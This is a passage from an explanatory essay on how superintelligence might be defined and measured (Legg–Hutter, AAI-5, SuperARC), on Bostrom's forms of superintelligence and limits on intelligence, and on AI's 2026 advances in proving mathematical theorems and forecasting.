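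They also predict that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, because people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. This prediction is less convincing, because a difference in design explains why a machine's abilities are uneven, but not why its weakest ability should stay below the human level. If all its abilities keep improving, an AI could remain as different from people as ever and still be better than them at what it does worst. In November 2026, researchers were still debating whether the evidence shows that the weak spots of such "jagged" systems are shrinking.

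### Measuring how fast a system learns

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, proposes rating systems by how fast they learn. A system has "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. For example, such a system wouldn't need to know any surgery in advance, as long as it could learn to operate better than every surgeon.

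The paper dismisses Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible because no agent with finite resources can be strong in every computable environment. An agent that divided its energy equally among infinitely many tasks would have none for any of them. This is a fair objection to requiring strength in every environment, but Legg and Hutter's formula has no such requirement. It gives nearly all the weight to a finite number of simple environments, so an agent can score high by concentrating on those.

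For a similar reason, Legg and Hutter deny that the "no free lunch" theorem refutes their measure. The theorem, which LeCun and his coauthors also cite, implies that no algorithm is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter answer that its standard versions weight all problems equally, which their measure doesn't do.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk publicly objected to LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised. They argued that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* replies that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two claims are compatible because the first is about an idealised brain and the second is about real ones. LeCun's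 point is more relevant to a contest between people and machines, since that involves real brains.

Speed of learning is easier to test than performance on every task, but it doesn't produce a single scale either. A system may learn languages quickly and card games slowly, so an overall score still depends on how much weight each task gets. The paper limits the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility" and leaves others to define that word, so they would also have to choose the weights.

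Which of two learners ranks higher can also depend on whether learning is measured in time or in experience. Suppose that a program masters a new card game in an hour by playing a million hands against itself, and a person reaches the same standard in a month after 500 hands. The program takes much less time, but the person needs far less experience. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that learns from little experience scores somewhat higher, because one that needs more experience misses rewards while it learns, but using less computing power doesn't raise the score.

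### The AAI-5 level

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* combines a single index with separate tests in each family of tasks. Its highest level, AAI-5, is superintelligence. An AI wins a family if its margin over human experts, m, reaches a threshold, ζ. Its coverage is then

Γ = number of families in which m ≥ ζ ÷ total number of families

An AI at AAI-5 must have a coverage (Γ) of at least 0.95 and must also reach the threshold in every family. The second condition makes the first redundant. With 20 families, a coverage of 0.95 would allow the AI to miss the threshold in one, but the second condition allows no misses. The paper acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 as a "reminder". If the second condition were dropped, the 0.95 would allow real exceptions, and AAI-5 would better fit the usual definition of superintelligence, since most versions require superiority in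 only "virtually all" domains.

The index combines ten abilities, such as planning, memory and coordination, each scored from 0 to 1. It uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a zero for any ability makes the whole index zero. Suppose two systems are scored on only three equally weighted abilities. One scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the other scores 0.5 on all three. The uneven system has a higher ordinary average, 0.63 against 0.5, but a lower geometric mean, 0.43 against 0.5. A further penalty for jaggedness would reduce the uneven system's 0.43 to 0.14.

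Penalising uneven systems makes sense if the aim is to measure breadth. But choosing to do so changes the ranking, as you would expect from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about Models X and Y.

The paper, by Przemyslaw Chojecki, is purely theoretical and gives no scores for real systems, but it includes a proof that a system at AAI-3, or "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in a finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that in every family where the AI's margin is still too small, the margin keeps growing at some minimum rate. A margin that does so will eventually pass any fixed threshold, so the open question is whether AI would really improve that steadily.

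### SuperARC

Researchers have tried SuperARC on real models, unlike AAI-5. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) bases the test on the same branch of mathematics as Legg and Hutter's formula. On this view, to understand data is to compress it, by finding a short program that can reproduce it and predict what comes next. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the team, describes the history of science as compression in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026). A theory of planetary motion, for instance, compresses a huge number of observations into a few rules.

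The researchers gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A correct answer could be a genuine formula, a list of the positions of the 1s, or an instruction to print the sequence as it stood. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that were correct formulas, correct lists and correct print instructions. Each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how well those answers compressed the sequences. A wrong answer earns nothing. ChatGPT-4.5 answered every question with a list, and its δ₂ was 0.419, so it scored 0.419 ÷ 10, or about 0.042. This was the best result of the 28 language models.

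| Model | Formulas | Lists | Print instructions | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-Mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

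AIXI and CTM/BDM, the team's own method, top the ranking with a perfect score of 1.000. CTM/BDM runs a very large number of small programs to see which produce a given sequence. Its score is not evidence that it is superintelligent, because it gets full marks "by design" and is also the tool the researchers use to measure compression.

The test also has no human score, so nobody can use it to tell whether a model is above the human level. A score of 0.042 might be far below what people would get, or above it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say people could solve such tasks in principle, but don't necessarily expect them to do well.

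The scoring is debatable as well. If a sequence is truly random, no formula is much shorter than the sequence, so printing it is about the best any mind could do. Yet the test gives that answer at most a hundredth of full credit. It also gives nothing for an ambitious formula that fails, so a model that copies the sequence can outscore one that searches for a pattern.

The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The researchers left these out of the main ranking because they suspected the models were recalling familiar sequences from their training data. The precaution was reasonable, but some of the better performance may have come from real skill.

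Strangely, newer models mostly did worse than older ones. When Nautilus suggests in the interview that developers are tuning their models for tests based on human abilities, Zenil agrees. But the same article opens with an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If models can solve problems like that while their SuperARC scores fall to zero, the test probably measures something much narrower than scientific ability. Zenil responds that the systems behind such successes are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to tools that follow explicit logical rules. This may explain part of the gap, but people who want to know whether AI outthinks them will care about the whole system.

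SuperARC also uses an unusual concept of superintelligence. Zenil defines it as being flawless at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted, and chose not to test social intelligence. A machine could therefore get a perfect score and be hopeless at negotiating, which would disqualify it under Bostrom's definition. Legg and Hutter objected to an earlier sequence test, the C-Test, which asks for the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, on the related ground that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". An agent also has to act and deal with the results. Their objection applies to SuperARC's sequences too.

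### Does outthinking humans require a single scale?

The outthinking criterion doesn't require a single scale. If a mind does better than people in every domain, it comes out ahead whatever weight each domain gets, as long as no weight is negative. Testers only have to compare the mind with people in one domain at a time, as in the AAI-5 rule about families. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept that a mind outthinks people without accepting that intelligence is a single quantity.

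The weights given to domains matter again if the mind only has to outperform humans in "virtually all" of them. Suppose it is 0.2 points ahead in 19 domains and 0.6 points behind in the twentieth. With equal weights, it is clearly ahead overall. Humans are ahead only if the twentieth domain carries more than a quarter of the total weight. That much weight would be odd for telling jokes, but not for social intelligence.

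The list of domains also needs limits, because no mind can win in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins a note by saying yes. After twelve rounds any sensible player will say yes again, but the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Even AIXI would lose to such a player here, so its maximum score doesn't mean that it does best in every environment.

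Whether an AI counts as superintelligent also depends on how finely the domains are divided. An AI that is better than doctors at medicine on average but worse at one rare disease passes if medicine is a single domain and fails if every disease is its own domain. Broad domains can hide the kind of strange error that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. Very narrow ones would make superintelligence impossible, since even a vastly superior mind will sometimes get a question wrong that a person gets right.

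A single scale is more useful for claims about how far ahead a mind is or how fast it is improving. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a vertical axis. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can be stated without a single scale. It only requires machines to keep getting better at designing machines, and researchers can track that ability by itself.

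## In what ways could a mind be smarter than ours, and is there a ceiling?

A machine could outdo human engineers by thinking faster than they do, by working in much larger numbers, or by having ideas that would never occur to them. Bostrom's 2014 book treats these as three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, describes them roughly as follows:

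- Speed superintelligence: a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster.
- Collective superintelligence: many smaller minds that work together.
- Quality superintelligence: a mind that can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, whether or not it is faster.

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a post to the transhumanist mailing list Extropians, gave an earlier version with only two forms, weak and strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster, perhaps after uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Strong superintelligence is also better in quality. Bostrom warned that the line between them might not be clear-cut.

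### Faster minds and more minds

Bostrom's example of weak superintelligence is an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain. The upload would get through a year of thought in under nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. If it asked someone a question and they took a minute to answer, the wait would feel like almost 17 hours.

Speed doesn't guarantee good thinking. A weak chess player who had a thousand times as long for each move would still misjudge many positions. But a fast mind can use the time to learn, and the upload could fit almost three years of chess study into a day.

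Adding more minds usually helps less than speeding one up, because some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence. A thousand people sharing the other 900 hours of work would need about 101 hours in total, even if they lost no time to coordination. One person working a thousand times faster would need one hour. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. A possible exception is work that benefits from people with different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

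Science may be a case where extra minds add little. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation, because scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues publish. Another commenter, who worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), replies that the easy discoveries have already been made. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple and earned a Nobel Prize, but each new one has been harder. Both claims are informal, and neither disproves the other. The cause matters because a superintelligent collective could fix poor organisation but couldn't create more easy discoveries.

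### Is quality a separate form?

Bostrom illustrates the case for strong superintelligence by comparing dogs and humans. However much you sped up a dog's brain, it would not become equivalent to a human's. Similarly, there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed.

Six weeks after the first post, Doug Bailey, a member of the list, asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans couldn't, given enough time and resources. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, answered that in principle it couldn't. A superintelligence would no doubt be computable, so a computer could do everything it does as a series of simple steps. People could work through those steps by hand and get the same results.

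People can follow written instructions, and in principle that is all it takes to simulate any computable mind. A dog can't, so it could never simulate a person, however long it had. The step from dog to human might therefore have no counterpart above humans, which is a serious problem for the analogy with the dog.

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, goes further. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He says that computers can help if the obstacle is speed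 or memory. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is in effect claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

That last step isn't justified, because a fact could have an explanation that only some minds can grasp. LeCun, who regards human intelligence as specialised, says in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) that we are general across the problems we can imagine, but there are many we can't. If so, people would have trouble noticing this limit on their intelligence.

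In *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited a national literacy survey in which over a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, what they lack is "software", meaning knowledge, culture and motivation. He compared them with a friend who will never learn Mandarin because he doesn't want to enough. Patel countered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that the "hardware" matters too. Deutsch answered that some factor nobody has measured might explain the similarity, which is possible, but he didn't identify one.

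Even if Deutsch is right about what people could do in principle, simulating a superintelligence by hand would take far too long. Suppose the superintelligence performs 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and a person with a pencil performs one. That person would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of its thought. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, they would need about 35 hours to simulate a second and about 14 years to simulate an hour.

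The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) makes a similar point about computers in *The AI Cargo Cult*. The theory that all computers are equivalent assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. Kelly uses this to question whether machines could think like people, but the objection applies equally to the hope that people could match machines by simulating them.

Bostrom himself concluded that superintelligences might have so much more processing power, and use it to find so many better methods, that it would be least misleading to call them qualitatively superior. He contrasted this gap with the one between people today and the ancient Romans. We know far more than the Romans did, but a gifted Roman child brought up today could do what we do. He thought that no amount of education would let us catch up if we were moved to an age of superintelligences.

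Simulating a mind also doesn't mean understanding it. Participants in the discussion of Deutsch's view cite the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. One of them adds that a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations behind modern electronics without knowing what they were for. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that engineers could in principle rewrite any AI as an enormous set of "if" statements, which a person could read but not understand.

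Deutsch would add the extra speed and memory to the person's own mind, so that they would understand the result. The participant with the kindergarten example accepts that someone who was slowly upgraded might come to understand anything, but doubts that they could then explain it to their former self. This seems right, and it means Deutsch's view can hold even if machines outthink everyone who hasn't been upgraded. According to the listing for *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), a February interview, he still believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. That belief is much more plausible if people get their upgrades as soon as the machines do.

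So quality is a separate form if "can't" means "can't in practice", as it does in Bostrom's definition. His book also argues that the difference might not last. Each form is directly suited to different tasks, but any could eventually create the others. For instance, a fast but otherwise ordinary mind could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better one.

### The advantages of digital minds

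Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over brains, all of which grow as computers improve. Two of them favour speed superintelligence. Input and output can be extremely fast, and today's language models already take in several books in seconds. Engineers can also speed up internal processing by running each step faster or running more steps at once.

Memory may do more to improve the quality of thought. A computer's working memory can be much larger than a person's, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet. A mind that could hold a country's entire tax code in mind at once might notice a contradiction that nobody would find by reading it one page at a time.

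Exact copying helps collectives. A company can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, whereas each human surgeon has to be trained separately. It can also pause the copies when there is no work and restore them from a backup. Identical copies can pool their experience by averaging the adjustments that each makes during training. This pooling has limits, because a recording of what someone else did isn't always enough to learn how to act.

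The sixth advantage is that an AI can change its hardware. It can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running, or spread itself over several. So far, people have to keep the brain they were born with.

Brains may have some advantages over machines. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that people think well partly because they communicate so slowly. Speech carries only a tiny part of what goes on in a brain, so people have to form deep models of the world and of each other to get their meaning across. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form such models. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) likewise traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to limited time, computation and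 communication. It argues that people get round these limits by building up knowledge over generations. Language models learn from that knowledge, so they may pick up human abstractions without having to invent them. Genewein and colleagues think this works at least to some degree, but leave open whether it is enough.

### What no mind could get round

The same paper lists six kinds of limit on any ASI:

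- Physics: No signal can travel faster than light, and there are limits on how fast matter can compute and how much information it can hold. A signal would need about 0.04 seconds to pass straight through the Earth. To a planet-sized mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person, that would feel like 42 seconds.
- Real time: If a mind can't simulate an organism or an economy precisely enough, it has to run an experiment and wait.
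- Manipulation of matter: Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible.
- Ignorance: Measurements are imprecise and information is often missing. No amount of intelligence will recover a lost poem if no trace of it survives.
- Complexity: Some problems grow too fast for any computer. If every extra item doubles the work, a mind that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.
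- Logic: No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

The limits from complexity are often less severe than they look, because they usually apply to the worst case or to perfect answers. For example, a delivery company can plan a good route without finding the shortest possible one.

Kelly mainly argues that intelligence alone can't overcome ignorance, because experiments take real time. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He points out that cells take days or years to respond to a treatment, and argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. This is an important correction to the idea that a superintelligence would solve every problem almost immediately. Kelly accepts that a very capable AI would speed up science,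 but he exaggerates the limits. A smarter physicist might find something in old data that everyone else had missed, or design one experiment that replaced ten.

All of these limits apply to people as well, but none sits at the human level. They therefore put a ceiling on superintelligence without giving any reason to think humans have reached it. They are also little help in predicting particular feats. Genewein and colleagues say, for example, that it isn't easy to work out from the list whether an ASI could cure ageing.

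### Is the human level a natural stopping point?

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, argues that human intelligence stopped where it did because of accidents of biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a computer could be as big as a building. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 75 metres per second, roughly four million times slower than light, and the brain can't quickly perform a calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds limits on the brain's energy supply and the reliability of its parts. It also cites the variation among people and between species as evidence that ability can increase.

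Kelly rejects the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, partly because animals have such different strengths. Squirrels can remember where they put thousands of acorns, which no human could do. This objection doesn't rule out a mind that beats people in every domain, but Kelly has two other arguments that might.

One objection is that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. This is often true when resources are fixed, but a machine can have far more resources than a brain. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, yet it is a better camera, calculator and music player than the separate gadgets many people owned in 2000. Similarly, a general AI could outthink humans even if specialised AIs were better still at their own tasks, and it could use those AIs as tools.

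Kelly also argues that nothing physical is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and humans might already be at it. It is reasonable to think there is a limit, but it could be almost anywhere, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped there. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes one way humans could be at the limit, in which every activity where machines dominate humans is balanced by another where humans dominate machines. The paper notes that this view gets harder to defend each time machines overtake people at something new.

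Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count. They expect any plateau to come from diminishing returns to computing power or from hard limits on its growth. It could still be near the human level, but only by chance.

### How long AI took to go from beginner to champion

Yudkowsky has argued that AI could pass through the whole range of human intelligence very quickly. As the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains the idea on his blog, Slate Star Codex, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from average person to Einstein in a day.

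In most of the games that researchers have studied, AI took decades to cross the range of human performance. The research group AI Impacts has compiled estimates for several tasks. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program that played like a beginner and ends in 2006, when the best program's rating passed the highest human one. Other estimates cover checkers (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020) and labelling photographs (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

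| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are rough. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and "top human level" means different things in different rows. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional who was not the world's best, and how it compares with people depends on how fast the rules let it give commands. In ImageNet, the "beginners" were five people who tried the task for AI Impacts, and the "champion" was one well-practised volunteer with an error rate of 5.1%. A program achieved an error rate of 4.5% in 2015.

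Chess provides a good test of whether progress stalls at the human level. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the best program went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, a gain of 43 points a year. By 2020 the best rating was 3558, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1631 for 1984, and measured from there, the gain up to 2006 was 58 points a year. Progress may therefore have slowed slightly after 2006, but it didn't stop. If ratings of programs and people were fully comparable, a player rated 3558 would be expected to score about 98% against someone with the highest human rating ever recorded, 2882.

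Draughts has a ceiling, at least against a perfect opponent. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no mind could beat a program that plays perfectly. Some programs could still be better than others at beating weaker players. The best people were already close to that ceiling. In 1994, the program Chinook drew all six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Designing medicines or running a country has no known equivalent of perfect play, so there is much more room to improve.

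Alexander considers several explanations for the slow crossings. One, from Grace, is that harmful mutations make people's abilities vary widely, just as breaking random parts of a machine can make it much worse. If so, we can infer little from the size of the range about how hard it is to build a better mind. Another is that brains didn't evolve for chess, so most people play it very inefficiently, like someone with a powerful computer who has to build a calculator out of blocks inside a video game. Alexander points out that this doesn't explain why self-driving cars were also stuck within the human range, since brains are good at recognising and avoiding objects. A third explanation is that the human range is huge, with Einstein as far above the average person as that person is above a mouse.

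Several of Alexander's readers suspect a selection effect, because people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. Nobody times a person against a spreadsheet, for example. If AI went from beginner to expert level at a task within a month, that task might never get a contest. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers often compare machines only with experts, so there is no record of when the machines passed beginners.

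The games are also a weak guide to general-purpose models, because engineers had to improve each chess or Go program separately. Training a larger language model can improve its law, programming and chemistry at once. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that models have been improving faster in recent years and reaching top scores on many benchmarks. A top score isn't always the level of a human champion, but the trend makes another 49-year crossing look unlikely.

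## Do machines already surpass humans in scientific reasoning?

Turner and Schneider list scientific reasoning first among the domains in which a superintelligence must surpass people, and it is where AI made its most famous advances in 2026. It includes choosing questions, forming hypotheses, proving theorems, making predictions, running experiments and explaining the results. By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they could make predictions about as well as professional forecasters. There was much less evidence that they could choose a good question or run a laboratory.

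### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked this pattern to a formula called the zeta function. He guessed that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the error in the best estimates of how many primes lie below a given number is about as small as it could be.

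On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his account of the work. Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a "toy setting", a much simpler problem. He guided Claude to the part of the real problem that resembled the simpler one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

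He gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each zero counts ten times, it has zeros at no more than 100 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate a whole number.

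The toy setting suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that the chain should have √X links to count the primes up to X, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments.

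The timeline in his note covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he also admitted to a limited command of some of the mathematics in the proof. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison seems fair. Claude went further than its user could have gone alone, but the user chose the direction, and most definitions of superintelligence concern what a machine can do by itself.

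### How Lean checked it

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this is less circular than it sounds, because the kernel follows strict logical rules and works quite differently from a language model like Claude.

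Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through the answers for this one:

- Does the code state the right theorem? Yes. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, so Alpöge did not write it.
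- Does the code compile? Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove exactly that statement? Yes, according to a separate tool built to compare the two.
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean? There is no sign of it. Every version of the kernel accepted the proof, and one took 28 minutes.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the day after its release. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, which also passed independent checks.

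### The Jacobian counterexample and Navier–Stokes

Alpöge and Claude had already disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move the points of a space. The formulas' Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch the space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomial formulas can always undo the move.

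To refute the Jacobian conjecture, someone only had to find one set of formulas that stretches space evenly and still can't be undone, for instance because it sends two different points to the same place. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem on 19 July. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. The result is therefore better evidence of skill than of speed.

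In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations that describe how fluids move. The model proved that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it an infinite speed after a finite time. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out that the proof requires a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, and that the case without such a force remains open. The proof also builds on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

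Aaronson puts the computing cost of the 166-page solution at $15 million or more, which would pay 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. Mathematicians had already spent far more effort than that on the problem without solving it, so the machine still compares well with them, even at that cost.

Sceptics could say that the famous problems behind these two results happened to suit AI. That is harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis because, as Mowshowitz stresses in his post, people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign that AI had become dangerously capable.

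### Choosing questions and forming hypotheses

People posed all three problems long before an AI could solve them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the first strategies. This may be partly because companies prefer to test their models on famous problems, where everyone will recognise a success. The importance of a new question is much harder to judge. For example, mathematicians took decades to find out how much of their subject depended on the Riemann hypothesis.

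The best evidence about hypotheses comes from an earlier attempt on the same problem. In August, someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it increased the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie where Riemann said they do. According to Anthropic, Claude then offered to write up this unplanned result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. TechSpot reports that the human mostly offered encouragement, including advice to "believe in itself".

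According to Anthropic's record, the session involved 54 hours of work across three days. One copy of Claude coordinated the others and did almost no mathematics. It sent them written briefs, usually with a forecast of what they would find, and required each to test its argument on a control case, a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for that function had to contain a mistake. A careful human scientist would work in much the same way.

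James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. He was more cautious about the full proof in November, saying it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques.

Outside mathematics, good hypotheses are harder to recognise. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked with the company's GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. VentureBeat describes the proposal as unverified and actively contested. A proof checker could eventually confirm its algebra, but it couldn't show that the theory describes nature.

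### Explaining

Buzzard, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* explains that besides certainty, they want concepts that show why a statement is true and that they can use elsewhere, which they call "theory building". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University is the most critical. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him as saying that the purpose of mathematics is to answer the question "why?", and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

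Some of the difficulty came from the way Alpöge released the proof. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he has admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and that he was joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a remark many newspapers took literally. Sernau's team has since produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write an account of the ideas in ordinary mathematical prose. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this account is 265 pages long and still lacks several steps.

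So AI can help to explain the proof, but nobody has shown that it can do so as well as a good mathematician. OpenAI's proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis in October came with a 199-page paper written by AI, and researchers have been frustrated by how badly such systems explain their arguments. Their explanations may improve. Rubinstein's draft took two days, and a human who had just proved the theorem might also have needed months to write it up clearly.

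### Predicting events and learning new tasks

AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that is open to people and machines and that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

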